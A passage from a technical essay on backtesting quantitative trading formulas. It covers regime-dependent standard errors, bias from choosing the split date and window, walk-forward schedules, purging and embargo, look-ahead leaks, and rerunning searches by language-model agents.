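Suppose that the formula's monthly returns have a standard deviation σ of 4% within a regime, its mean monthly return varies across regimes with a standard deviation τ of 0.8%, and the holdout lasts 36 months. Noise then adds 16/36 = 0.44 to the variance of the estimated mean. If the holdout covers one regime, variation between regimes adds 0.64, and the standard error is √1.08 = 1.04% a month. If it covers six regimes of six months each, that variation adds only 0.11, and the standard error falls to 0.74%. A formula with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.6 has a mean return of about 0.69% a month, which is smaller than either standard error. If regime means are normally distributed, its mean return would be negative in about one regime in five.

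A longer holdout reduces the noise term, but the regime term shrinks only if the extra years include new regimes. The table gives the standard error of the average monthly return for the same σ and τ.

| Length of holdout | One regime throughout | New regime every three years | New regime every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.04% | 1.04% | 0.74% |
| 6 years | 0.93% | 0.74% | 0.52% |
| 12 years | 0.87% | 0.52% | 0.37% |
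| 30 years | 0.83% | 0.33% | 0.23% |

In a single regime, the standard error never falls below 0.8%. A formula with a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 27 years of data to reach an expected t-statistic of 2 when regimes last three years, and about 14 years when they last six months.

The usual standard error doesn't account for this. Dividing the standard deviation of the 36 monthly returns by √36 gives about 0.67% in either case, because all the months in a regime share the same u, which doesn't add to the scatter around their average.

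The value of τ matters most and is hard to estimate. If τ were 0.4%, the standard error for 36 months would be 0.78% with one regime and 0.69% with six, so the number of regimes would hardly matter. If τ were 1.6%, the standard errors would be 1.73% and 0.93%. One regime gives no information about τ. Six regimes of six months give very little, because the average return in each has a standard error of 1.63%, twice the τ in the example. A researcher could look for evidence in a longer history or in the records of similar formulas, but the search period is a poor guide because the program chose the formula for doing well there.

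The model also assumes that regimes are independent and equally long. If the means of every pair of the six regimes had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.90% instead of 0.74%. If one regime lasted 26 months and the other five lasted two months each, the standard error would be 0.89%. In either case, the six regimes would be equivalent to fewer than two independent, equally long ones.

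Averaging over past regimes also assumes that future regimes will resemble them. If other investors discover the formula and trade on it until the profit disappears, that average will not predict the formula's later performance.

The relevant standard error also depends on what the investor wants to know. The model estimates a long-run mean, but an investor who has good reason to expect the holdout's regime to continue next year needs only that regime's mean and can ignore the regime term. The standard error is then 0.67%, and a recent holdout in one regime is better evidence than an older one spread over six. If next year brings a new regime, the investor has to add another τ² to the variance for the new draw. The standard error for next year's mean is then 1.31% after a holdout with one regime and 1.09% after a holdout with six.

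A holdout that spans several regimes can also hide a failure. A formula that earns 1% a month for 30 months and loses 2% a month for six still averages 0.5% a month, which looks respectable. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (Casini, 2018) gives the example of a forecasting method that works from the mid-1980s until 2007, fails until 2012 and then recovers. If half of the record is used for testing, a comparison of average errors before and after the split could easily miss the failure, although a forecaster who had known about it would have changed the method. Casini's test instead compares average errors in short blocks of time and looks for the largest gap, so it does not need a label for each regime.

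### The split date as a hidden trial

The researcher also chooses when the holdout begins. If they try several dates and report the one with the best result, they have run a search on the test data, even if the formula never changed.

Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how much searching for the best split date raises the rate of false successes for a simple type of forecast. They compare a benchmark regression with one that has an extra, worthless predictor. They refit both regressions as each new observation arrives, then test whether the extra predictor reduced the squared error between the split date and the end of the record. A test at the 5% level gives a false success 5% of the time if the researcher fixes the date in advance, but about 15% of the time if the researcher tries every date between 10% and 90% of the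 way through the record and keeps the best. With five worthless predictors, the second rate rises to nearly 22%.

Most of the false successes come from late split dates, which leave short test periods. Searching only the split dates between 80% and 90% of the way through the record raises the false success rate above 10%. The test is most likely to detect real predictors, however, when the split is early and the test period is long.

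Hansen and Timmermann conclude that an early split is better for testing. However, an early split leaves a formula search with fewer years of data. Worthless formulas reach higher scores by luck on a shorter record, so the program is more likely to choose one. Hansen and Timmermann do not have this problem because they know the form of their model from the start.

One correction for choosing among split dates takes the smallest p-value across all of them and applies a stricter threshold. With one extra predictor, that p-value must be below 1.3% to keep the true error rate at 5%.

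They also tested whether the default spread, the gap in yield between lower-rated and top-rated corporate bonds, helps predict monthly returns on the S&P 500. The data ran from 1926 to 2010, and every test period ended in December 2010. For test periods starting between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, the p-values were consistently below 5% to 10%. For earlier or later starts, the spread had no significant predictive power. The smallest p-value was 3.4%, but it rises above 10% after the correction. The evidence seems to depend on including the early 1970s, and earlier research had found that returns were unusually predictable after the first oil shock. The dividend yield did better. Its smallest p-value was below 0.1% and remains significant after the correction.

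A researcher who tries only one start date for the test period may still benefit from other people's searches. Hansen and Timmermann point out that a research community can try many dates and influence which one an individual picks. Starting the test period in a particular year because earlier papers did is therefore not an independent choice.

Choosing the training window that gives the best result can also produce false successes. Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, simulated records of 200 observations and fitted forecasts on rolling windows, which drop the oldest observation each time a new one arrives. When they tried every window from 30 to 170 observations and kept the best result, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% gave false successes in 17.5% to 25% of cases. Trying only five window sizes still gave more than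 13%, and large samples do not remove the effect.

Rossi and Inoue also found the opposite error, in which a single arbitrary window can miss a relation that appears only partway through the record. They propose calculating the test statistic for many window sizes, taking either the largest value or the average, and comparing it with critical values that account for trying many windows.

They applied this method to models of exchange rates between 1973 and 2008, using a forecast of no change as the benchmark. With the 120-month window of an earlier study, a model based on inflation and economic output beat the benchmark for only two currencies, the Canadian dollar and the British pound. Testing many window lengths gave considerably more evidence of predictability, mostly with short windows. This would make sense if the relations were changing, because a short window drops data from the old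 relation sooner.

Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, warn that a test with one split date can be affected by anything unusual about that date. Fixing the date in advance prevents a researcher from choosing one that gives a favorable result, but the result still depends on what was unusual about the date.

The econometrician Francis Diebold goes further, concluding from Hansen and Timmermann's results that researchers would do better to test a model on all the data. In the settings Hansen and Timmermann study, holding data out makes the test less powerful and brings no extra benefit. This is a strong argument when the researcher specified the model in advance and the relation is stable. It does not apply to a formula that a program picked from thousands, because the test would include the data used to pick it.

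### A short success in Chinese convertible bonds

*Cross-Bond Panel Learning for Next-Day Price Forecasting of Chinese Convertible Bonds* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is a good example of how a favourable test period can mislead. Zhong, Wang and colleagues tried to predict the next day's price of 100 convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares in the issuing company. The benchmark forecast was that tomorrow's price will equal today's. They used neural networks, not discovered formulas, and predicted each bond's price instead of ranking the bonds, but the problem of a short test period is the same.

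The researchers trained a small and a large network on data from 2022 and 2023, used the first half of 2024 to choose settings, and tested on the following 18 months. They averaged the forecasts of five versions of each network that differed only in their random starting values. To see whether the results were stable, they also tested each half-year separately, after retraining the networks on all earlier data except the most recent six months, which they reserved for validation. The figures below are the share of the benchmark's squared error that each network removed, so a negative figure means the network did worse than the benchmark.

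| Test period | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | +0.45% | +0.48% |
| First half of 2025 | −0.35% | −0.42% |
| Second half of 2025 | −0.78% | −2.38% |

A holdout ending in December 2024 would have shown both networks beating the benchmark, but the gains were not statistically significant (p = 0.41 and 0.32). Both networks then lost to the benchmark in each half of 2025.

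The evidence that the reversal reflects a change of regime is weak. Most of the losses were not significant either. The clearest was the large network's loss in the second half of 2025, where the 95% interval excluded zero but the main test gave a p-value of 0.069. The results would look much the same if the networks had no predictive power in any of the three periods. Conditions did become harder in the third period, when the benchmark's typical error rose to 3.0 yuan from 2.0 in the first two.

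The 18-month test has 29,514 forecasts, but bonds move together, so Zhong and colleagues treat each of the 367 trading days as a cluster in their significance tests. Among the bonds where the small network did worse than the benchmark, five accounted for 74% of the excess squared error. Some of these bonds moved by almost 50 yuan in a single day.

Over the full 18 months, the small network's result was −0.35%, with a p-value of 0.45. The researchers calculate that its true improvement is unlikely to exceed 0.45% of the benchmark's squared error. This rules out a large gain but not necessarily a useful one. A forecast with a correlation of 0.03 with the outcome, as a good stock formula might have, can remove at most 0.03², or 0.09%, of the squared error. The test was too short to detect an improvement that small.

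A single test period could detect a small loss in accuracy when the loss was steady. Adding each bond's average past price change to the benchmark made the forecast only 0.27% worse, but the p-value was below 0.001. The adjusted forecast differs from the benchmark by nearly the same amount every day, so the comparison has little noise.

### The case for a single split

A single split takes less compute than walk-forward retraining because the search runs only once. Repeating one of the 40,000-evaluation searches from the AlphaPADI study at ten dates would take 400,000 evaluations, and repeating a search by language-model agents would take ten times as many model calls.

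A single test period is easy to keep sealed. The researcher can remove one block of recent data before the search begins, or leave it with someone else, and record the date they first open it. With many test periods, each period later becomes training data, so the researcher has to control access at every step.

A score from a sealed holdout also needs no correction for the number of trials, as the simulations with worthless strategies showed. Gençay similarly points out that a hypothesis fixed in advance involves only one trial, so the deflated Sharpe ratio's threshold drops to the ordinary benchmark.

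One test can also be enough to reject a formula. Gençay tested a gold trading system that was already in use, with its rules fixed before the test. The system had returned 34% from 2007 to 2016, but it lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, while gold gained 257%. The 95% interval for its Sharpe ratio ran from −0.77 to 0.49, so nine years of data were not enough to establish whether the system had any merit on its own. It did clearly worse than holding gold, however, with a p-value below 0.001. Because gold rose strongly in those years, the test is weak evidence of how the system would compare in a falling market.

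The best argument for a single split is that it tests the exact formula the investor will use, with the same weights. Repeating the search at each date tests a series of different formulas, so the average score measures the search procedure more than any one formula.

This advantage lasts only as long as the formula stays the same. The weights in AlphaPADI's pool come from data that end in 2020. An investor using the pool in 2026 could keep those weights, which have passed a test but are years out of date. Weights refitted on data up to 2025 might suit the current market better, but the resulting forecast would be untested.

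## How walk-forward testing works

Walk-forward testing lets an investor who plans to refit a formula's weights every year try that plan on past data. The resulting score measures the whole procedure, not any one set of weights.

Robert Pardo, a developer of trading software, presented the method in his 1992 book *Design, Testing and Optimization of Trading Systems* as a way to choose the settings of a trading rule. A trader might find that a 20-minute moving average earned the most from January to March and test it on April's prices. The trader would then choose again using February to April, and test on May. Researchers now use the same procedure for neural networks and pools of discovered formulas. At each retraining date, they may refit only the weights, repeat the entire search, or do something in between.

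### The procedure

Current versions usually place a validation block between the training and test data. The steps are:

1. Choose the lengths of the training, validation and test blocks, and the step by which they will move. A step as long as the test block gives test periods that neither overlap nor leave gaps.
2. Fit the candidates on the training block.
3. Choose among them, and among any settings, by their scores on the validation block.
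4. Freeze the chosen forecast.
5. Score it on the test block and store the daily results.
6. Move all the blocks forward by one step and return to step 2, until the data run out.
7. Join the stored results into one long record and compute the final score from it.

Wright (2026), in *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions*, separates estimation, selection and measurement. Nothing from the test block may influence estimation or selection. As with a single holdout, changing the procedure after seeing the joined record and rerunning it introduces selection bias.

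Some researchers refit once more before freezing the forecast. *When and How Should a Power Trader Engage in Arbitrage?* (2026), a study of electricity trading, uses the validation block to choose the settings, then trains the final model on the training and validation blocks together. The training data then run right up to the test period, but no data remain for checking the final fit. That rules out early stopping, which halts a neural network's training once its validation error stops falling.

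### A schedule for 2010 to 2025

Suppose a researcher has data from 2010 to 2025 and uses five years for training, one for validation and one for testing, with a step of one year.

| Fold | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2010–2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
| 2 | 2011–2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
| 3 | 2012–2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 2019–2023 | 2024 | 2025 |

Six years of data must come before the first test year, so 16 years of data give ten test years. The year 2016 is the test year of fold 1, the validation year of fold 2 and a training year in folds 3 to 7. This causes no leak, because every fold that trains or validates on 2016 tests a later year.

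An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from the joined record has a standard error of 1/√10, or about 0.32, compared with 0.58 for a three-year holdout. A single split could test a formula fitted on 2010 to 2014 over the same ten years, 2016 to 2025, but by the end the newest data used to fit its weights would be eleven years old, compared with at most two years in the walk-forward schedule.

The way a researcher combines the test periods can change the measured performance. Suppose a strategy earns 10% with 5% volatility in one year and loses 10% with 20% volatility in the next. Its annual Sharpe ratios are 2 and −0.5, which average 0.75, yet over the two years it earned nothing. A researcher can avoid this error by computing one ratio from the pooled daily returns, and can report the yearly figures alongside it.

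Belyakov (2026), in *AlphaZeroBeta*, tested a neural network that allocates money among the shares of a stock index. Each round used 36 months of data for training, six for validation and six for testing, which gave 22 test periods from 2014 to 2024. For the S&P 500, Belyakov reports a Sharpe ratio of 1.61, with a standard deviation of 0.48 across the test periods and nine random starting points for the network. Noise alone should give half-yearly Sharpe ratios a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the reported 0.48 looks too small.

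Joining the test periods also requires a choice about what happens to the portfolio between them. Belyakov started each period with no holdings, and the network took about ten trading days to build its positions, which caused a small dip in the results each time. A real investor would carry the old portfolio into the new period and pay to trade the difference, so a realistic record includes the cost of those trades.

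### Purging and embargo

An outcome measured over several days can cross the boundary between two blocks. Suppose a formula predicts the return over the next 20 trading days, measured from close to close. The score for the last trading day of 2015 is then paired with the return over the first 20 trading days of 2016. If that observation stays in the 2015 data, the researcher is fitting or selecting on returns from 2016, the test year.

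Purging removes such observations. An observation from 20 trading days before the last day of 2015 can stay because its outcome ends at the year's final close, but the researcher has to drop the 20 dates after it. If trades take place at the next morning's opening price, the outcome ends one day later and the researcher has to drop 21 dates. The boundary between the training and validation blocks needs the same treatment. Dropping 20 dates removes only a small part of a five-year training block, which has about 1,260.

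Without purging, the outcome for the last day of 2015, which is in the training data, would share 19 of its 20 days with the outcome for the first day of 2016, which is in the test. A slowly changing predictor would also have nearly the same value on both days, so the model would train on an observation almost identical to the first one in the test.

*Calibration Bets on the Past* (Ye, 2026) keeps every observation and assigns each to the block in which its five-day outcome ends, so no training outcome extends into a later block. The first four forecasts in each block were made just before the boundary, and part of their outcomes falls in the earlier block. Deleting them would be slightly stricter. Deletion is unnecessary when only the predictors overlap an earlier block, because a forecaster would have had those data at the time. The networks in Ye's study use 64 days of past data, which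 may extend into an earlier block for this reason.

Purging does not make the remaining observations independent. Lis, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026), in *Information Flow and Market Risk*, tested whether financial news helps to forecast the volatility of eleven American shares. They purged the last 1, 5 or 22 dates before each block, to match the forecast horizon. But they measured volatility over the previous 252 trading days, so the outcomes on the two sides of a boundary are still calculated from mostly the same days. The shared data were already public, so this is not a leak, but it makes forecast errors persist for months. The test data therefore contain less information than the number of days suggests.

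Their conclusions changed greatly with how much dependence the significance tests allowed for. They compared a benchmark with and without news in 33 combinations of share and horizon. When the tests allowed only for overlap over the forecast horizon, news helped in two cases and hurt in 30. When the tests allowed for a further year of dependence, news helped in none and hurt in three.

An embargo is an additional gap after the test period, used when the training data include later dates. For example, a researcher might test on 2018 and train on all the other years. Purging would remove the training dates whose outcomes overlap those of the test, but a 60-day average calculated in January 2019 would still contain prices from late 2018, and the market in January may still be reacting to December's events. The researcher therefore also drops the training data just after the test period, such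 as 50 days in a 1,000-day record.

Walk-forward testing needs no embargo after the test period, as Lis and colleagues point out, because each fit uses only data from before its test period. The test year becomes training data in later folds, but those folds test the model on later years.

### Scaling, stock lists and settings

The rule about past data applies to every number that the procedure uses, including some that researchers choose before they fit anything.

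Researchers usually standardize predictors by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both of which should come from the training block. If they come from the whole record, the turbulence of 2020 affects how large a 2014 price change appears.

The list of shares can also contain information about the future. Today's S&P 500 leaves out companies that collapsed or shrank and includes companies that joined because their shares had risen. A formula that buys recent losers looks better on such a list than it would have been in practice, because many losers that never recovered are missing. Ye used 501 current members of the S&P 500 for data going back to 2008. The bias probably matters less there than in a trading test, because the study measures how much accuracy a network loses at lower numerical precision, and both versions use the same shares.

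For six indices, Belyakov used the stocks that belonged to the index on each date. The historical lists for the Shanghai Composite were incomplete, so the study used its February 2025 members throughout. Shanghai had the highest Sharpe ratio of the seven indices, at 1.63, but the S&P 500 reached 1.61 with historical membership, so these results do not show how much the fixed list helped.

Company and economic data also have publication dates. Belyakov assumed that a company's accounts became public 60 days after the period they cover, so accounts for a quarter ending on 31 March would enter the data on 30 May. Where the original versions of economic statistics were unavailable, the study delayed the figures by one publication period so that later revisions could not affect earlier forecasts.

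Hyperparameters are settings that fitting does not determine, such as the size of a neural network. Ye chose them once, by training on 2009 to 2015 and validating on 2016, and kept them for all eight test years from 2018 to 2025. Lis and colleagues also chose them once, on each share's first 252 usable observations. Choosing once takes little compute, and no later result can influence the choice. But the smallest training set in Lis and colleagues' selection had only 41 observations, and settings that suited one early period may work poorly in later ones. Choosing them again in each fold avoids relying on one early period but takes more compute.

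### Leaks in a correctly ordered test

A test can keep its training, validation and test blocks in chronological order and still use information from the future. *When Alpha Disappears* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much several such errors inflate results by starting with a clean walk-forward test, changing one rule at a time, and recording how much the Sharpe ratio rises.

The data covered 439 companies from the S&P 500 and 186 from the CSI 300 between 2010 and 2024, with a test in each year from 2016 to 2024. Six types of model predicted returns over 5 or 20 days. One was a fixed momentum rule that ranks shares by their return over the past 20 days. The others ranged from ridge regression, a linear method that pulls coefficients toward zero, to neural networks. Each day, the portfolio held the top tenth of shares in equal amounts, with trading costs of 0.05%.

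In the clean version, the models used data up to one day's close and traded at the next day's opening price. The Sharpe ratios were modest, from −0.20 to 0.79 in the United States and from −0.01 to 0.93 in China. The table shows how much each error changed the Sharpe ratio. The ridge figures are for 5-day forecasts, where the clean ratios were 0.68 and 0.84. The averages cover the four more complex models at both horizons.

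| Error | Ridge, US | Ridge, China | Complex models, US | Complex models, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling statistics extend three days into the future | +19.43 | +21.70 | +12.10 | +15.68 |
| Trades use the day's opening price, but signals use the whole day's data | +21.65 | +26.16 | +12.04 | +15.94 |
| Scaling uses the full record | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| Links between related shares use future returns | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.11 |
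| Trades use the same closing price as the signals | −0.03 | −0.16 | +0.07 | +0.06 |

The same-day opening error is easy to make with daily data because one row of a price table holds a day's opening, high, low and closing prices and its trading volume. A program that reads the whole row and then buys at the opening price can select shares that rose later that day. The error raised even the simple momentum rule's Sharpe ratio by 5.4 in the United States and 6.3 in China, because the rule's 20-day return includes the latest day. The momentum rule doesn't use the future-looking statistics, so they did not affect it.

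Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation on the 2024 test by replacing the day's high, low, close and volume with values a trader would have had at the opening. The Sharpe ratio of the flawed ridge test then fell by 35 in the United States and 20 in China, while that of the clean version hardly changed.

Scaling with the full record did almost no harm here, probably because it passes on only one mean and one standard deviation per predictor, and a linear model can offset a change of scale by changing its coefficients. The result may not hold for other kinds of scaling. The benchmark also does not measure the bias from a flawed list of shares, because every version used the same companies.

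For the ridge model, the two large errors raised the Sharpe ratio in all nine test years, in both countries and at both horizons. Good results in every fold are therefore no evidence against a leak, because the same faulty code runs in every fold. A Sharpe ratio of 20 would make most researchers suspicious, but an error that raised the ratio by 0.3 would not, and it could make an ordinary formula look promising.

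### Rolling and expanding windows

The schedule above uses a rolling window. With an expanding window, the training block would grow from five years in fold 1 to 14 years in fold 10. *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) describes both as forms of walk-forward testing and warns that either can still overfit to the one order in which past events occurred.

A rolling window makes folds easier to compare. Ye kept the training length at seven years so that differences between test years could not come from the amount of training data. With an expanding window, a better result in 2025 than in 2016 might reflect only nine more years of training data. Lis and colleagues use expanding windows for their main results and rolling ones as a check.

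For forecasting itself, the choice of how much old data to use is a trade-off between bias and variance. Old data reduce the noise in an estimate but bias it if the relation has since changed.

Suppose a formula's mean monthly return shifted by 1 percentage point 36 months ago, and its monthly returns have a standard deviation σ of 4%. A researcher wants to estimate the current mean in order to decide how much weight the formula deserves. Averaging the last 36 months with m older ones moves the estimate towards the old mean by m / (36 + m) of a point, which is the bias. The variance of an average over 36 + m months is 16 / (36 + m). The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

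mean squared error = (m / (36 + m))² + 16 / (36 + m)

With only the 36 recent months, the error is 16/36 = 0.44. Adding 10 older months introduces a squared bias of 0.05 but cuts the variance to 0.35, for a total of 0.40. Adding 36 older months cuts the variance to 0.22 but raises the squared bias to 0.25, for a total of 0.47. The best estimate therefore includes a little data from before the break.

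More generally, if the mean shifted by δ points n months ago, the window with the smallest error is 2n²δ² / (2nδ² − σ²) months long, or about 46 months in the example. When n is no more than σ² / (2δ²), which is 8 months here, each older month added to the window reduces the error. The table shows the results of the same calculation at different times after the break, assuming 60 older months are available.

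| Months since the break | Error with recent data only | Best number of older months | Error with that number | Error with all 60 older months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.67 | 60 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 12 | 1.33 | 24 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 24 | 0.67 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 36 | 0.44 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 60 | 0.27 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

A year after the break, keeping everything is much better than using only new data. After three years, keeping everything is worse.

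### Choosing a window without knowing the break

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, worked out this trade-off for regression forecasts. For a single normally distributed predictor with a mean of zero, and noise that is equally large before and after the break, they found that

expected squared forecast error = σ² + ω²(β₁ − β₂)² × v₁(v₁ + 2) / (v(v + 2)) + σ² / (v − 2)

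β₁ and β₂ are the predictor's coefficients before and after the break, ω² is the predictor's variance, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The window has v observations, of which v₁ come from before the break. The first term is unavoidable noise, the second is the squared bias, and the third is the error from estimating a coefficient on limited data.

The best window therefore includes more old data when the break is small or recent, or when the predictor is weak relative to the noise. Pesaran and Timmermann also show that a rise in noise at the break favors keeping more old data, because the older observations are more precise. If the old period was much noisier than the new one, a forecaster may do better to discard the old data.

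Financial predictors are very weak, which favors long windows. Suppose a signal for one asset has a correlation of 0.03 with the next day's return, and the correlation then drops to zero. By the calculation used for the monthly example, every old observation still reduces the squared forecast error until about 1 / (2 × 0.03²) = 556 trading days after the break, or more than two years. A smaller squared error does not guarantee a profit, however, because an investor following the formula during those two years would pay trading costs on a signal with no value.

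The derivation assumes that surprises in the outcome do not affect later values of the predictor. A reversal formula violates this assumption, because yesterday's surprise return is part of today's five-day price change. Pesaran and Timmermann had studied forecasts based on an outcome's own past values in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*. For these forecasts, the best window also depends on whether the break makes the series more or less persistent.

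In practice, nobody knows the size or date of a break. In the monthly example, a shift of 1 point would be hard to detect, because the difference between the average of the 60 months before the break and that of the 36 months after it has a standard error of 0.84 points. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore suggest methods that do not require an estimate of the break. One is to hold back the most recent observations, try windows of different lengths and choose the one that gives the best forecasts of those observations. Another is to average the forecasts from many windows. They expect a single window to work well when a break is large and clear, and averaging to work better when breaks are small.

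*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) describes a rule that drops a longer window when its estimate differs too much from that of a shorter one. For example, if the mean shifted exactly 250 days ago, half of a 500-day window is out of date, so its average is off by half the shift. The squared gap between the 500-day and 250-day estimates is then about a quarter of the squared shift, and the rule chooses the 250-day window if the squared gap exceeds a threshold. The rule reacts to noise if the threshold is too low and misses moderate shifts if it is too high.

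Djogbenou (2026), in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, deals with relations that drift smoothly instead of breaking. The models summarize a large set of economic series in a few common factors, then use those factors to forecast. For a rolling window of R observations out of a record of T, the error in the estimated coefficients is of order

1/√R + R/T

The first part is estimation noise, which shrinks as the window grows, and the second is the bias from drift, which grows with the window. The two are equal when R is T^(2/3), or about 32 months for a 15-year monthly record. That figure is only illustrative because it ignores the sizes of the noise and the drift.

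Djogbenou's method estimates those sizes from the data. It first fits a regression on a longer pilot window, allowing the coefficients to change steadily over time, and uses it to estimate what the forecast should be at the latest date. It then picks the rolling window whose forecast is closest to that estimate. Unlike earlier methods, the criterion also accounts for errors in the estimated factors. In simulations, the method reduced forecast errors substantially.

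A short rolling window also drops old data that become useful again if old conditions return. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) notes that in the financial crisis, forecasts based on short windows did not reflect past turbulence because the windows contained none. The paper also argues that the full record may be best for selecting predictors even when a shorter window is better for estimating their coefficients, and concludes that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose the window.

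### How often to retrain

More frequent retraining takes more computing time. On a single graphics processor, one training run in Belyakov's study took about 2.6 hours for most indices and 4.8 hours for Shanghai. The full experiment had 1,386 runs (22 folds, seven indices and nine random starts) and took about 12 days on a machine with eight faster processors. Retraining every month instead of every six months would take six times as long, or about 72 days. Refitting the weights of a pool of formulas takes far less computing time than repeating a search, so some researchers refit more often than they search. In *Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing* (2026), the weights change every four months and the search runs again every twelve.

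New weights also cause trades. If successive weights differ mostly because of estimation noise, the investor pays trading costs to move between equally good portfolios.

On the other hand, infrequent retraining makes a strategy slow to react. Suppose the relation between predictors and returns changes on 1 January 2016, and the researcher uses the yearly schedule above. The forecasts for 2016 and 2017 use only training data from before the change. The 2018 forecast has one new year in its five training years, and the 2022 forecast is the first to use only new training data. Refitting on the training and validation blocks together would bring the first new data into the 2017 forecast. With an expanding window, six of the 14 training years for the 2025 forecast would still predate the change.

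Lis and colleagues retrained even less often, with five test blocks for each share. Their first model for Apple trained on 316 observations and then made forecasts for more than four years, from June 2002 to July 2006. They attribute their results partly to infrequent retraining and the early choice of settings, and do not treat the results as conclusive evidence about the more complex methods.

Retraining more often does not solve the whole problem, because data from a new regime accumulate slowly. In the monthly example, an estimate based on only n months of new data has a mean squared error of 16/n, while keeping the old mean, if it is known exactly, gives an error of 1. The new estimate becomes more accurate than the old mean only after more than 16 months, however often the researcher retrains. Moving from yearly to monthly retraining replaces, on average, only about 9% of a five-year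 rolling window with newer data.

A researcher can tune the interval, the window length and the choice between rolling and expanding windows to improve the joined record. Five window lengths, two window types and four intervals give 40 versions of the same test. If all 40 were worthless and independent, the best would be expected to score 2.2 standard errors above zero, or a Sharpe ratio of 0.69 over ten test years. Real versions share most of their data and formulas, so the inflation would be smaller, but Rossi and Inoue's simulations of window choice show that it can still be serious.

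A researcher can avoid this by fixing the settings before the first test, as Ye did with hyperparameters, or by choosing them inside each fold using only earlier data. The second approach makes the choice of window part of the procedure being tested. Averaging over several windows removes most of the need to choose. A researcher who reports several versions can instead correct the significance tests for all of them. Lis and colleagues ran 792 tests with expanding windows and 792 with rolling ones, and also corrected for all 1,584 together.

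## Refitting a formula or searching for it again

At each date in a walk-forward test, a researcher can keep the formula unchanged, refit only its weights, or run the whole search again. Combining the results across dates gives a record of the same length for all three methods, but a good record supports a different claim for each.

| What the researcher redoes at each date | What a good record supports | What it leaves open |
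|---|---|---|
| Nothing | This exact forecast kept working after the search ended | Whether a version with newer weights would work |
| The weights | These formulas carry useful information, and this rule for weighting them extracts it | Whether the formulas would have worked with their original weights |
| The search and the weights | This search tends to find formulas that work in the following period | Whether the latest formulas work |

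*FaVOR* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that search for formulas, chose one combination of formulas for each market, using 2015 to 2019 for training and 2020 for validation. It then tested each combination in every year from 2021 to 2025, changing only the numerical cutoffs for each share from year to year. The combinations earned a positive excess return every year on both the CSI 500 and the S&P 500.

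A frozen test is the clearest way to look for decay because nothing else changes. On the CSI 500, the information ratio was 1.71 in 2021, 0.45 in 2022, 1.20 in 2023, 0.13 in 2024 and 0.58 in 2025. Noise alone could account for this decline, because a ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1 and the five ratios have a standard deviation of only 0.64. Their average is 0.82, or 1.8 standard errors above zero. The S&P 500 average is 1.14, about 2.5 standard errors above zero.

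### Why a good search can return a bad formula

Suppose an investment firm has rerun its search every January for ten years, and the joined record of returns has a Sharpe ratio of 0.6. If the search produces a new formula this January, the record contains none of that formula's returns.

The record is weaker evidence for the new formula when the search's results vary more in quality. Suppose the true Sharpe ratios of the formulas the search finds have a standard deviation of 0.5. Measuring each formula over a single test year adds a standard error of 1, so the average of ten measured ratios estimates the search's true average with a standard error of √((0.5² + 1²) / 10) = 0.35. The new formula's true ratio also varies around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the uncertainty about it is √(0.35² + 0.5²) = 0.61. A hundred test years would cut the uncertainty about the average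 to 0.11, but the uncertainty about the new formula would still be 0.51. If the true average is 0.6 and the true ratios are normally distributed, about one new formula in nine has a negative true ratio.

A firm that will trade whatever formulas the search returns over many years can accept this, because good and bad formulas will average out, but an investor who puts money into this year's formula alone bears the whole risk that it is bad.

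The record does help in judging a new formula, because past reruns are direct evidence of how often the search finds real ones. A pass on a holdout is convincing only if the search finds them fairly often, as the earlier example with one real formula in 100 showed.

That evidence applies only if the firm leaves the search unchanged. New operators, new data or a new language model make it a different search with no track record. Hindsight is also a problem, as it is with a single holdout, because a program designed in 2026 and run on data up to 2019 can reflect knowledge that nobody had in 2019.

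### Backtesting the discovery system

Researchers usually test a discovery system only on the formulas it produced at one date. *Beyond Prompting* (2026) uses only the earlier part of the data to decide which new formulas to admit, and reserves the later part for the final check. This keeps the holdout clean but evaluates only one run of the search. *Auto-Alpha* (2026) evaluates a library of 105 formulas selected in hindsight. It cautions that without counts of rejected ideas, differences between types of formula do not measure how hard each type is to discover. *FactorBench* (2026) compared many discovery systems and found that their relative advantages changed between the discovery period and later data.

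In *Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing*, Pan, Ding and Giesecke found that none of the five earlier systems they examined had rerun its search at a second historical date. They point out that a search may produce a good formula because it is sound, because it leaks information from the future, or because it happened to get a favorable stretch of data. The Sharpe ratio from a single run cannot distinguish these explanations. They propose rerunning the entire search at a series of past dates, each time using only the data available then.

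SEADS uses the language model GPT-5.2 to plan a batch of ideas, turn each idea into a formula and write the code. An automatic check rejects code that could read future data, and the remaining formulas go through a series of statistical tests. The rank-IC must have a t-statistic of at least 3, a threshold that rises with the number of candidates tried and reaches about 3.8 after 300. The average rank-IC must also have the same sign in the search window and in the ten years before it. The formula's correlation with every measure in a reference set must stay below 0.7, so that the library does not fill up with copies of known signals. In the first search, an average of 14 out of 300 candidates passed.

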